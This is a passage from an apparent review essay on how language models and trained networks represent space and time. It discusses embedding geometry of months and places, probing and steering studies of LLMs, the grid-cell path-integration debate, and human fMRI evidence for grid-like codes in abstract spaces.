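Text has no walker, but counts of which words occur near one another do much the same job as T. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what geometry those counts should produce. Let Pᵢ be how often word i occurs and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j occur within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more. Their table of associations is

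Aᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

An entry in the matrix A is positive if its two words occur together more often than chance predicts. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, choose the vectors so that the dot product of any two words' vectors approximately matches their entry in A. When the vectors have too few dimensions to match every entry, the methods keep only the eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues.

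The next step is an assumption about symmetry. Suppose that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so that April and June are associated as strongly as September and November. The part of A that covers the months then has the same form as M for the ring, and its eigenvectors are again waves. With x as the position around the year, scaled so that a full year has length 2, the vector for a month is proportional to

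[√λ₁ cos πx, √λ₁ sin πx, √λ₂ cos 2πx, √λ₂ sin 2πx, …].

In Wikipedia, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them. If σ is the distance over which the association fades, then λₙ is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), so slower waves always have larger λₙ. The first two components form a circle. The third has two cycles per year, so in three dimensions the circle bends up and down into a saddle shape. The seven weekdays should behave like the seven places, to the extent that their associations have the same symmetry.

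(The circle is less dominant here than in the successor table. In a word embedding it is the dot products of the codes that match the table, so variance follows the eigenvalues and not their squares. If a network stored the seven-place M this way, the first pair of waves would carry 62 percent of the variance instead of 84.)

Years lie on a line with two ends, so the waves no longer fit a whole number of cycles, and the first two components trace an open arch. Positions on a map vary in two dimensions. Because cities and states aren't evenly spaced, Karkada and colleagues computed the patterns for them numerically. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the country.

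The theory also explains why a linear probe can read off a year or a latitude. The probe can add up waves of increasing frequency until they approximate a straight ramp, as a Fourier series does, so no direction in the vectors has to stand for latitude. With the top r components, the squared error falls at worst in proportion to 1/r for years, which lie on a line, and 1/√r for places, which lie on a map. Halving the squared error may therefore take twice as many components for years and four times as many for places.

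### Testing the symmetry account

Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. Associations between months, and between years, did depend mainly on the interval between them. The embeddings followed the predicted curves closely, with small kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, formed similar shapes for months, years and American states.

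The exceptions show that a language model's map of time or space shares its dimensions with spelling, grammar and tokenization. "May" was out of place on the circle of months because it is also a verb, and in Gemma it moved into place only when the prompt made clear that the word was a month. Gemma tokenizes years digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 had unexpectedly similar activations. For the states, Gemma's strongest component mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from shorter ones, and the published maps leave that component out.

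In the most informative experiment, the researchers edited the table so that any two months appeared together only as often as chance would predict. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order. The order came from the months' associations with other words. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, which is enough to place December far from August even if the two never share a sentence. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

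This is good evidence that the circle comes from the words that appear near the names of months. Deleting the sentences that state a relation may therefore not keep the map out of a model, because hundreds of other words carry the same information.

The evidence is weaker for full language models. The proofs cover word embeddings, and the support for Gemma is that its representations have a matching shape. Karkada and colleagues didn't retrain a language model on altered text to test where its map comes from, or change any activations to test whether the model uses it.

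### Places and dates that probes can read

Researchers found maps in language models before there was a theory to explain them. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed names of places, people, works and events to Llama 2 (a family of open models from Meta) and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name. The probes for places predicted latitude and longitude, and the others predicted a date. Their accuracy is measured by R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

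| Names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Error, 70B, ordinary test | Error, 70B, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

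Nonlinear probes did little better. As discussed in the first section, a probe can supply the map itself, here by learning the latitude of each country from its training examples. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time, with the results shown in the last two columns. For each name, the error is the share of other names whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Guessing would give an error of 0.5.

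In this test, the error barely rose for dates. It more than doubled for countries, though it remained far below chance, and it came close to chance for New York's boroughs. The probes tended to put a held-out country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model lays out places in its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into latitude and longitude. They also pointed out that a hierarchy of regions that ignores national borders could produce the same result.

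In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) gave Mistral 7B about 20,000 place names from Britain, Italy and four American states. Instead of using a latitude probe, they tested whether each neuron had similar values for nearby places. Across three layers, 1,841 neurons (15 percent) did. The activation of one rose steadily from northern to southern Italy. The 15 percent figure probably overstates how many neurons track location, because each prompt also named the country, province or state, so neighbouring towns often shared some of their text. The trend across Italy is harder to explain this way, because no prompt mentioned north or south.

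The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only some of which are active at a time. Only about 150 of its 32,768 features ever responded to a place name, and 67 of those, more than two in five, formed clear geographic clusters.

A more flexible probe shows that the layout is curved. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the probe's target in advance, whereas *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) used a probe that learns which functions of the year or location it can predict best. In Llama 2 7B, the release years of songs, films and books lay along a bent curve that roughly separated the decades. American places lay on a folded sheet, and many of its features corresponded to single states. The wave theory predicts such curves and folds. The state features also suggest that the sheet reflects both continuous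 position and named regions, as one would expect if both influence the text.

### Experiments that changed the activations

All the results for places so far come from decoding. De Sabbata and colleagues did not intervene on their model, and neither Gurnee and Tegmark's latitude probes nor Modell's sheet of American places shows that the model uses the layout. There is more evidence that models use their layout of dates.

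Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activation had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They fixed its activation at various values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book appeared. Changing this one neuron could change the predicted decade in every example they showed. This shows that the neuron influences the output, but a single value that rises with the date is only minimally map-like.

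Modell's experiment comes closer to the first section's test of shifting an activation along the layout. For 1,400 works, Modell added a vector for a target year to the activation at the end of the title, then measured how likely the model was to give a release date within two years of that target. The vectors for all 70 target years came from one curve in three dimensions. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14 of 32, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from layer 20 onward. The model still answered with a year about as often as it did without steering, except when the target was in the 1950s.

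The effect was far from total, and its strength varied considerably with the target year. But three dimensions can't hold 70 perpendicular labels, so if moving through this space changes the answer from one year to another, the model must be using directions that the years share. This is fairly direct evidence that the model uses the geometry of its timeline.

The central study of weekdays and months is *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues. They found the circles in several models. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they also showed that changing the position on the circle changed the model's answer to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. On a circle, adding two days is the same rotation from any starting day. But the models may not rely on rotation alone. *Arithmetic in the wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues,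 2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If so, the circle might identify the day while the addition happens elsewhere.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces a curved representation through the whole computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks. Many documents wrap their text at a fixed width, so predicting the next token requires tracking how much room is left on the line. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to add up their lengths. Its running count of characters lies along a curve that twists through several dimensions. Some attention heads rotate this curve to line it up with a similar curve for the line width, and the match is strongest when little space is left. The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next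 word. The researchers checked this account by changing the activations.

The twists help keep nearby counts distinct. On a straight line from 0 to 80 characters, 40 and 41 would be almost indistinguishable. A separate dimension for every count would keep them apart but take up a lot of space. A rippled curve is a compromise, and its ripples correspond to the faster waves in Karkada and colleagues' account. Unlike a stored date, though, the count is something the model has to compute afresh for every line. The statistics of text may explain the curve's shape, but they don't explain how the model moves along it.

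Claims about the layout of a described scene need more caution. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and looked for a direction in the activations for each of six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. After PCA, "left" and "right" pointed in opposite directions, as did "above" and "below", and the sum of "above" and "right" nearly matched the direction for the diagonal (cosine 0.99). In the full activations, the cosine for such sums averaged only 0.40.

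Reducing a few average vectors to a few dimensions tends to make them look tidier, and the sentences about diagonals already contain the words for both directions. Tehenan and colleagues also added the directions to the activations and report that the model uses them for its predictions. They counted an edit as successful if the output contained the words for the target relation. That measure doesn't distinguish making the word "above" more likely from changing where the model represents the cup. A better test would change the cup's represented position and then ask about a third object whose relation to the cup follows only from the layout.

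### Whether a map from text is a world model

One argument against treating this geometry as a world model is that the same circles and coordinates appear in word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that compute nothing. If a table of word counts already contains the geometry, finding it in a language model can't show that the model has learned anything beyond word counts. The geometry also reflects how places are written about more than where they are. Two towns on either side of a border may be an hour's walk apart but rarely appear in the same documents, so a map made from co-occurrence would separate them. Such a map also doesn't show how anything changes. Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that the representations they found are not a dynamic causal world model, only an ingredient that such a model would need.

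The other answer is that how a map was learned shouldn't count against it. Words for nearby places and times occur together because those places and times are close in the world writers live in, so a model that compresses the text recovers some of that world's structure. Karkada and colleagues even describe a form of perceptual grounding in models trained only on text. If learning from co-occurrence disqualified a map, it would also disqualify the hippocampal map on Stachenfeld's account, in which place cells get their codes from which places follow which.

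The second answer correctly explains where the geometry comes from, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. A world model also has to represent change, and the network has to rely on it. The layout of American places in Llama 2 has so far met neither condition. The network does use the timeline, at least for release dates, but the timeline stores a fact about each title and doesn't represent change. The line-break code comes closest to a world model because it tracks a state that changes with every token and the model uses the result, though it covers only the width of a page.

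## Grid-like units in networks trained to track position

Claude 3.5 Haiku's running count of characters is a kind of path integration along a line. Researchers have trained much smaller networks on the two-dimensional version, mostly to find out why brains have grid cells. Several reported that grid-like units appear once a network learns to track its position, but later work showed that most networks learn the task without them, and that whether they appear depends heavily on the output format the researcher chose. The task alone therefore doesn't determine how a network represents position, so knowing the task isn't enough to predict what to look for inside the network.

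### Velocity in, position out

In the usual setup, a simulated animal wanders around a square arena, often 2.2 metres on a side. The network receives the animal's starting position, and after that only its velocity at each step. It has to output the animal's position throughout, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Most of the networks in this debate use the same update:

g(t+1) = s(W g(t) + I a(t) + b).

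Here g(t) is the activation at step t, a(t) is the movement, W and I are matrices of weights, b is a list of constants, and s is a function applied to each unit separately. If s is the rectified linear function (ReLU), it sets negative values to zero. If s is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), it keeps each unit's activation between −1 and 1.

In a variant, the movement selects the weight matrix instead of being one more input:

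g(t+1) = s(W(a(t)) g(t) + b).

Using a separate matrix for each movement makes path integration much easier. Suppose two units hold cos(kx) and sin(kx), where x is the position along a corridor and k sets the spacing of the wave. A step of length d rotates the pair through an angle kd, whatever x is, so the same matrix works at every position. In the standard update, the step instead adds a fixed vector, I a, which does not rotate the pair, so the network has to construct the rotation from its recurrent weights and the function s.

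The researcher also chooses the form of the output, called the target. The simplest target is a pair of coordinates. Alternatively, the network can be trained to reproduce the activity of many simulated place cells, each with its own preferred location. Each cell's activity may be a Gaussian bump around that location or a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bump minus a wider, shallower one, leaving a positive centre with a negative ring around it. All these targets specify the same position, but they have very different effects on the units inside the network.

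### Three early claims

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained recurrent networks on velocity inputs in two-dimensional arenas. The networks had tanh units and output plain coordinates. Some units developed grid-like maps, while others responded near the walls or in parallel bands. Grid-like and border units emerged during training in an order that matched studies of developing animals. But Dorrell and Whittington note that the networks' grids were often square, not hexagonal.

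In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal units in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. They used a more complicated network, in which a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains (an LSTM) fed a further layer that contained the grid-like units. During training, they randomly silenced half of that layer's units at a time (dropout). As the section on detection methods described, Sorscher and colleagues found that these units had no higher grid scores than filtered noise. They also found that the network couldn't track position outside the arena it had trained in. When they removed a wall and the simulated animal walked through the gap, the units' activity usually froze at the values it had reached at the boundary.

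Sorscher and colleagues got clearer results from a simpler network, with 4,096 recurrent units and no gates. They used difference-of-Gaussians targets and replaced tanh with ReLU to keep activity from going negative. Many units then developed regular hexagonal maps. A mild penalty on large weights also helped the network keep tracking position well beyond the walls. The stable activity patterns of the trained network formed a torus, as grid-cell activity does in rats. This result is the most convincing of the three early claims, and most of the later argument is about its cause.

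### Why the target favours a hexagonal lattice

Sorscher and colleagues first published a theory of these grids in 2019. It reduces the problem to choosing one unit's map g, a list of activations at every location, so that the place-cell targets P are easy to reconstruct from it:

minimise ‖P − g gᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1.

The first term alone is PCA, so its solutions are waves, as in the earlier examples. The shape of the target determines which waves are strongest. With a plain Gaussian bump, the strongest pattern is flat. Subtracting a wider bump weakens the widely spaced waves, so the strongest waves have an intermediate spacing.

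Take a narrow bump with a standard deviation of σ, and a wide one with twice the standard deviation and a quarter of the height, so that they have the same volume. The strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is then proportional to

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²).

This is zero for the flat pattern and largest at k ≈ 0.96/σ, which corresponds to a wave that repeats about every 6.5σ. For a bump with σ = 12 centimetres, that is 78 centimetres. At least in an unbounded room, PCA alone doesn't determine whether such waves combine into stripes, squares or hexagons.

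The second term, σ(g), penalises negative activity and breaks the tie. The table adds up waves of height 1 whose crests meet at the firing spots:

| Pattern | Waves | Highest point | Lowest point | Lowest point in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Square lattice | 2, at 90 degrees | 2 | −2 | −2.00 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 3, at 60 degrees | 3 | −1.5 | −1.22 |

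The last column is the fair comparison, because the constraint gᵀg = 1 gives every map the same overall size. A hexagonal lattice has the smallest penalty because its peaks are tall and its troughs are shallow. Sorscher and colleagues reach the same result using the mathematics of pattern formation. The leading term of the penalty that differs between patterns depends on triples of waves whose frequency vectors sum to zero. Three vectors of equal length sum to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle.

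Their simulations matched this theory in three different architectures. Broad targets without a negative surround gave square grids, adding the surround gave irregular patterns, and adding a nonnegativity constraint as well gave hexagonal grids. One of the three architectures was a single-layer network like the one described earlier, with no movement to track. The equation above has no velocity term either, so it is unclear how much the result depends on path integration.

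### More than 11,000 networks

In 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks to track position, varying the architecture, activation function, training algorithm, target and random starting weights. A network passed the tracking test if its average error was below 10 centimetres, and it counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8. Most networks passed the tracking test, but few had any grid-like units.

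The results depended mainly on the target:

| Target | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates | None |
| Gaussian bumps | None beyond filtered noise |
| Difference of Gaussians with equal heights | None |
| Difference of Gaussians with other heights | Rare |
| Difference of softmaxes | In some networks, depending on the width and starting weights |
| Difference of softmaxes, with varied widths and several fields per cell | None |

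Schaeffer and colleagues found the "difference of softmaxes" in the code of earlier papers. At every location, the code scales the narrow bumps so that they add up to 1 across all the place cells, does the same with the wide bumps, and subtracts the wide from the narrow. This roughly balances the volumes of the two bumps, as in the worked example. But the papers described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights. Taken literally, that formula gives a place cell whose activity is zero at its own preferred location and negative around it, which makes the flat pattern the strongest again.

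Even a difference of Gaussians with suitable heights rarely worked. Schaeffer and colleagues searched the region where the theory allows lattices and found one run out of 1,086 with better grid scores than the softmax networks. In that run, the narrow bump was about 3.6 times as high as the wide one, close to the ratio of 4 in the worked example. Two repeats of the run with different random seeds gave poor scores.

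Nearly every network also learned only one grid module, whereas a rat has several, each with a spacing roughly 1.4 times that of the module before it. The researcher chose the width of the target, which determined the spacing, so the spacing wasn't a prediction about brains.

The result in the last row of the table may be the most damaging. Real place cells have fields of different sizes, and many have more than one field. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets these properties, the networks tracked position just as accurately but learned no grids.

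The share of networks with grid-like units means little by itself because it depends on which settings the sweep includes. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, which should have made grids more common. The comparison between targets is better evidence. It shows that a network can learn the task equally well with or without grid-like units, and that the choice of target, which is unrelated to tracking accuracy, determines whether they appear.

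### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues replied to the 2022 paper in November of that year with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded with *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They wrote that Sorscher and colleagues had treated the 2022 paper as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning and had argued that the theory already accounted for its results.

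The fine-tuning objection is less serious, because a brain could simply use the parameters that work, as Dorrell and Whittington point out. Whether path integration causes the grids matters more, and Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case that it doesn't. The target that produces grids doesn't improve tracking, and it also produces them in networks that receive no velocity. The 2023 article by Sorscher and colleagues says that nonnegative firing and centre-surround outputs are essential, but its highlights attribute the grids to path-integration training combined with nonnegative firing and leave out the target.

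The two groups also disagreed about plain Gaussian targets, which are easier to justify biologically. In its reply, the other group claimed that these can produce lattices with the right settings, and released code to show it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a more complicated network, similar to Banino's, and that its lattices were square. Reducing the dropout removed the lattices without making tracking worse. In the simpler network, they tried bump widths from 5 to 50 centimetres, and neither ReLU nor tanh units did better than filtered noise. Xu and colleagues had separately found that Gaussian targets gave lattices only with an extra constraint. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that Gaussian targets alone don't produce grid cells.

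Both groups' results on sensitivity to the target's width can be correct. The reply showed stable grids for widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and saw the grids disappear, including in networks with 4,096 units, the published size. But a result that holds only within a couple of centimetres of the best width isn't very robust.

Trained networks only partly match the theory. With the targets that worked best, switching from tanh to ReLU raised hexagonal scores, but it raised scores for square patterns even more, and both kinds of unit appeared in the same network. Schaeffer and colleagues trained for 20 times as long as Sorscher and colleagues had, so too little training can't explain this result. The theory treats each unit's map as a fixed function of position and leaves out how a recurrent network learns that function. It also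 assumes that different units' maps are perpendicular, although the shifted copies in a grid module overlap. The theory explains well which targets make a hexagonal lattice possible, but it doesn't predict whether a given network will learn one.

The negative surround is harder to defend, because recorded place cells fit a plain Gaussian better. Sorscher and colleagues interpret the surround as inhibition that grid-like cells send to neighbouring place cells, and argue that any outputs with the same spatial correlations would also work. The proposed inhibition could be a useful prediction about the brain, but Dorrell and Whittington say there is currently no evidence for it.

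Sorscher and colleagues also compared their network with recordings from 778 entorhinal neurons in rats. In a linear regression, the network's units predicted the neurons' rate maps almost as well as another rat's neurons did, and better than a set of perfect grids did. But random maps with the same means and correlations as the recordings did essentially as well, and so did Banino's network, whose supposed grid cells were no better than noise. The match is therefore weak evidence that the trained network works like the rat's entorhinal cortex.

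### Why a grid is inefficient, and when it pays off

Networks can also learn grids without tracking movement. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*, trained a network without recurrence to preserve short distances. Moving a small distance in the room had to change the activation by a proportional amount:

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ c‖Δx‖,

where c is a constant. Together with a constraint on capacity, this was enough to produce hexagonal units. Conversely, *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) describes a network that path integrates without any grid cells. Path integration is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for hexagonal units.

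Path integration seems to affect how the grid-like units align. In networks that only encode position, the lattices tend to fall into two groups with axes 30 degrees apart, unlike in real grid cell modules. Dorrell and Whittington report that adding path integration aligns the axes, both with Pettersen's distance rule and with Sorscher's targets.

Their explanation begins with a weakness of grids as a code for position. Because a module's pattern repeats, none of its cells can distinguish the places where it repeats, and adding more cells doesn't help. Stretching or rotating some of the lattices would help, because those cells could then distinguish places that the others can't. A code designed only to represent position accurately would therefore not keep a module's lattices aligned. But alignment makes position easy to update, because the module can then use a single update rule everywhere.

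Dorrell and Whittington's January 2026 review combines this point with two others. The code must also stay within biological limits, such as low and nonnegative firing rates, and the system that reads it must be able to use combinations of cells. Twenty cells that are each either on or off can represent 20 positions if each position has its own cell, but more than a million if each position has its own combination. With combinations, however, a single cell no longer identifies a position, and a linear readout, which only adds up weighted activities, can't respond to just one combination.

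The training objective has to reward combinations too. Suppose that two positions should have different codes. A linear objective penalises the dot product of their activations, which for activations of length one is 1 − d²/2, where d is the distance between them. Increasing d from 3 to 4 units then earns seven times as much as increasing it from 0 to 1, so training keeps separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. The nonlinear objective in Dorrell and Whittington's review instead penalises

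exp(−d²/2σ²).

When d, measured in units of σ, increases from 0 to 1, the penalty falls from 1 to 0.61, but when d increases from 3 to 4, the penalty falls only from 0.011 to 0.0003. Training therefore concentrates on separating positions that the code still confuses, which combinations of modules do well.

When neurons are scarce, the optimal codes in their calculations are:

| | Linear objective | Nonlinear objective |
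|---|---|---|
| Position only | Place cells | Cells with several irregularly placed fields |
| Position and path integration | One grid module | Several aligned grid modules |

When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells outperform grid cells in all four cases, because the network can use a separate cell for each position. A large network may therefore gain little from learning a grid.

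This account is more plausible than "path integration produces grid cells", and its three requirements fit most of the conflicting results. There is less evidence that they produce several modules. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution. Both use the nonlinear objective that they and their colleagues proposed, and in both the movement selects the weight matrix. One is their own. The other is from the critics, Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network to path integrate and spread out its code, without any position targets.

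Other networks rely on more specific constraints to produce grids. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) presents a recurrent network with the distance-preserving property built into its update. Dorrell and Whittington count it among the models that produce a single module. Redman, Acosta and colleagues found that the task also matters, with weaker grid cells and stronger border cells in networks that had to track several agents at once.

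### Band-like units do the tracking

A network's grid-like units may not be what tracks position, although they are in the standard attractor model of grid cells. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2008) presents a hand-designed network of this kind. In such models, local excitation and longer-range inhibition maintain bumps of activity on a sheet of cells. When the animal moves, cells tuned to its direction of movement push the bumps across the sheet in the corresponding direction.

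Sorscher and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in their trained network. They arranged its units on a sheet according to their maps, but the individual connections showed no clear pattern, and the units didn't divide into groups that pushed in different directions. They saw excitation at the leading edge of each bump and inhibition behind it only when they added up the effects of all the units. They concluded that the trained network resembles the hand-built one collectively, but not unit by unit.

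Other experiments point to a different mechanism. Schøyen and colleagues and Pettersen and colleagues both found that networks with the standard update also learn band-like units, whose maps are parallel stripes. Dorrell and Whittington report that these units seem to do the path integration, and that the network can still path integrate without its grid-like units. Pettersen and colleagues tested this by cutting the velocity input to different subsets of recurrent units. Subsets with higher grid scores contributed less to path integration.

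In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) cut connections between groups of units to trace how the network turns velocity into position. The band-like units receive velocity first, then work with the grid-like units to update the position, which the grid-like units output. Dorrell and Whittington summarize this as the network splitting one two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones.

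Each set of stripes needs to track only a phase, meaning how far the animal is through the current stripe cycle. After a movement d, the two phases change by

φ₁ → φ₁ + k₁·d and φ₂ → φ₂ + k₂·d,

where k₁ and k₂ are vectors that point across the two sets of stripes. If the first set runs north to south and repeats every 60 centimetres, a 15-centimetre step east moves φ₁ forward by a quarter of a cycle, and a step north leaves it unchanged. If k₁ and k₂ have the same length and are 120 degrees apart, then

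cos φ₁ + cos φ₂ + cos(φ₁ + φ₂)

is a hexagonal lattice. The network can compute this from the two phases, and in this idealised version removing the hexagonal unit leaves both phases intact. The target explains why such units form anyway, since it rewards a hexagonal code whether or not the network needs one for tracking.

The same calculation weakens one piece of evidence for grid-based tracking. Each phase goes around a ring, and two independent rings together make a torus. Finding a torus in the network's activity therefore can't show whether grid-like or band-like units maintain it.

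One result still conflicts with this account. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the units with the highest grid scores from their network, tracking became much worse, but removing the lowest-scoring units had comparatively little effect. They left the output weights unchanged, so if grid-like units carry the location to the output, removing them would damage the output even if other units still tracked position correctly. That may explain the first result, but it doesn't explain the second. An idealised striped map has a grid score of −1, so band-like units should have been among the lowest-scoring units, and removing them should have made tracking worse. Nobody seems to have settled this by trying both interventions on the same network. Training a new probe on the surviving units would also help show whether the network had lost the position itself or only its connection to the output.

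The brain may well work differently. Some entorhinal neurons respond to both a grid of locations and a direction of movement, as the hand-built models require, and connections estimated from spike timing match the shifted pattern in those models. Disrupting grid cells in mice while sparing other spatial cells impaired path integration. No trained network with the standard update has yet reproduced this mechanism. Dorrell and Whittington consider the discrepancy unresolved.

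Interpretability researchers looking for the computation may be wrong to focus on the units that most resemble a known brain code. Ranking the units in one of these networks by grid score and examining the top 25 would favour units that represent the location and could miss those that update it. Pettersen and colleagues found the band-like units' role by blocking the velocity signal, which any unit that updates the location would need. Researchers can use that test without guessing in advance what the map looks like.

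## Networks that separate relational structure from content

Path integration works in any space, physical or abstract, where steps combine in a regular way. In any family, going from a person to their mother and then to her sister leads to an aunt. A network that stored such rules separately from the people could apply them to a new family and infer relationships missing from its data. Several groups have built networks with this separation. Part of the motivation came from brain scans suggesting that people represent abstract spaces with some of the same brain machinery they use for rooms.

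### Grid-like signals for birds and people

In 2016, Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues looked for the 60-degree signal while people thought about shapes. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* (Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves, 2020) describes the task. The stimuli were drawings of a bird whose leg and neck lengths varied, so each drawing was a point in a two-dimensional space and a gradual change of shape was a path through it. The ratio of the two length changes set the path's direction. Participants learned which Christmas symbols went with which shapes. In the scanner, they watched the bird change for one second, imagined the change continuing for another four, and chose the symbol they would have reached.

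The six-cycle signal appeared in a set of regions overlapping those active in spatial navigation, and it was consistent between sessions more than a week apart. Constantinescu (2016) warns in Figure 2 that its whole-brain map probably overestimates the effect, but the study used that map only to choose regions and ran its statistical tests across separate scans.

The birds were visible and changed smoothly, but Park, Miller and Boorman (2021), in *Inferences on a multidimensional social hierarchy use a grid-like code*, tested a space that participants could not see. The 21 participants learned how 16 people ranked in competence and popularity. They learned each ranking on a separate day, from pairs of people one rank apart, and never saw the two rankings combined.

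In the scanner, participants chose the better of two business partners for an entrepreneur. The value of a partnership was the pair's higher competence rank multiplied by its higher popularity rank. Suppose the entrepreneur ranks 1 in competence and 3 in popularity. A partner with ranks of 4 and 1 makes the partnership worth 4 × 3 = 12, while a partner with ranks of 2 and 4 makes it worth 2 × 4 = 8. Participants who had passed a 95 percent criterion in training chose correctly on 98.7 percent of trials.

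People closer together in the combined space evoked more similar activity in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. Two independent codes, one per ranking, would produce the same distances without a two-dimensional map, because the squared distances add. Participants could also do the task without a map by looking up each person's rank in two separate lists.

The six-cycle signal is better evidence, because it depends on the direction of the line from the entrepreneur to the partner, a direction that neither list contains. Park and colleagues found this signal in the entorhinal and medial prefrontal cortex, and found no such signal at four, five, seven or eight cycles. A second scan about nine days later gave a similar result.

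### Mixed replications and other explanations

Some later studies also found the grid-like signal in abstract spaces. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* reports it in the entorhinal cortex for a space of changing values. Zhang, in *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation*, replicated it with Greebles, a family of made-up objects. But people's performance in that experiment rose and fell three times over a full circle of directions. A three-cycle pattern that isn't a perfect sine wave can also contain a six-cycle component, so some of the signal might reflect how hard each direction was.

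Other results are partial. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* describes its evidence of grid-like activity as incomplete. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, had 18 people follow changes in how pleasant and how intense an emotion was. They found a six-cycle effect in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex but none in the entorhinal cortex, where the scans were noisier. The effect was also small, with an average correlation between activity patterns of 0.080 when two directions were aligned with the supposed grid and 0.073 when one was not.

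Kaya and colleagues found no six-fold symmetry. They played 22 Italian speakers artificial sounds that glided between vowels in 30 directions, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The activity seemed to follow phonetic features instead of an arbitrary grid. But each sound lasted only 240 milliseconds, and scalp recordings may miss signals that a scanner would detect.

The signal isn't dependable for physical space either. Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues (2026), in *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals*, preregistered their analysis and moved 110 people passively through a virtual room. They found no six-cycle signal on either side of the entorhinal cortex, and the data favoured its absence by factors of about seven and nine. The seven-cycle control was significant on one side, though inconclusive in a Bayesian analysis. The passive task may explain the missing signal,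 because passive transport also disrupts grid cells in rodents. However, *Entorhinal grid-like codes and time-locked network dynamics track others navigating through space* found no significant entorhinal signal in 45 people who steered for themselves. If the method can miss a code for rooms, one failure with vowels is weak evidence about abstract spaces in general.

Even if a signal is genuine, people might not use it to solve the task. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* reports that when the relevant map rotated, people's behaviour adapted quickly but the grid-like signal in the parietal cortex lagged behind, so that signal can't explain the early transfer.

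*A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models* (Mok and Love, 2019) disputes the idea that people reuse navigation circuits for concepts. It proposes a general learning method that groups similar experiences into clusters. When experiences cover a space fairly evenly, as when an animal wanders around a box, the clusters spread out and produce place-like and grid-like units. Everyday concepts have more dimensions and people sample them unevenly, so the same method produces less regular codes. On this account, bird space may look grid-like because the experimenters built a flat two-dimensional space and sampled it in every direction.

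The human evidence is therefore moderate for a direction signal in some abstract spaces and much weaker for a grid that people apply to whatever they think about.

### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

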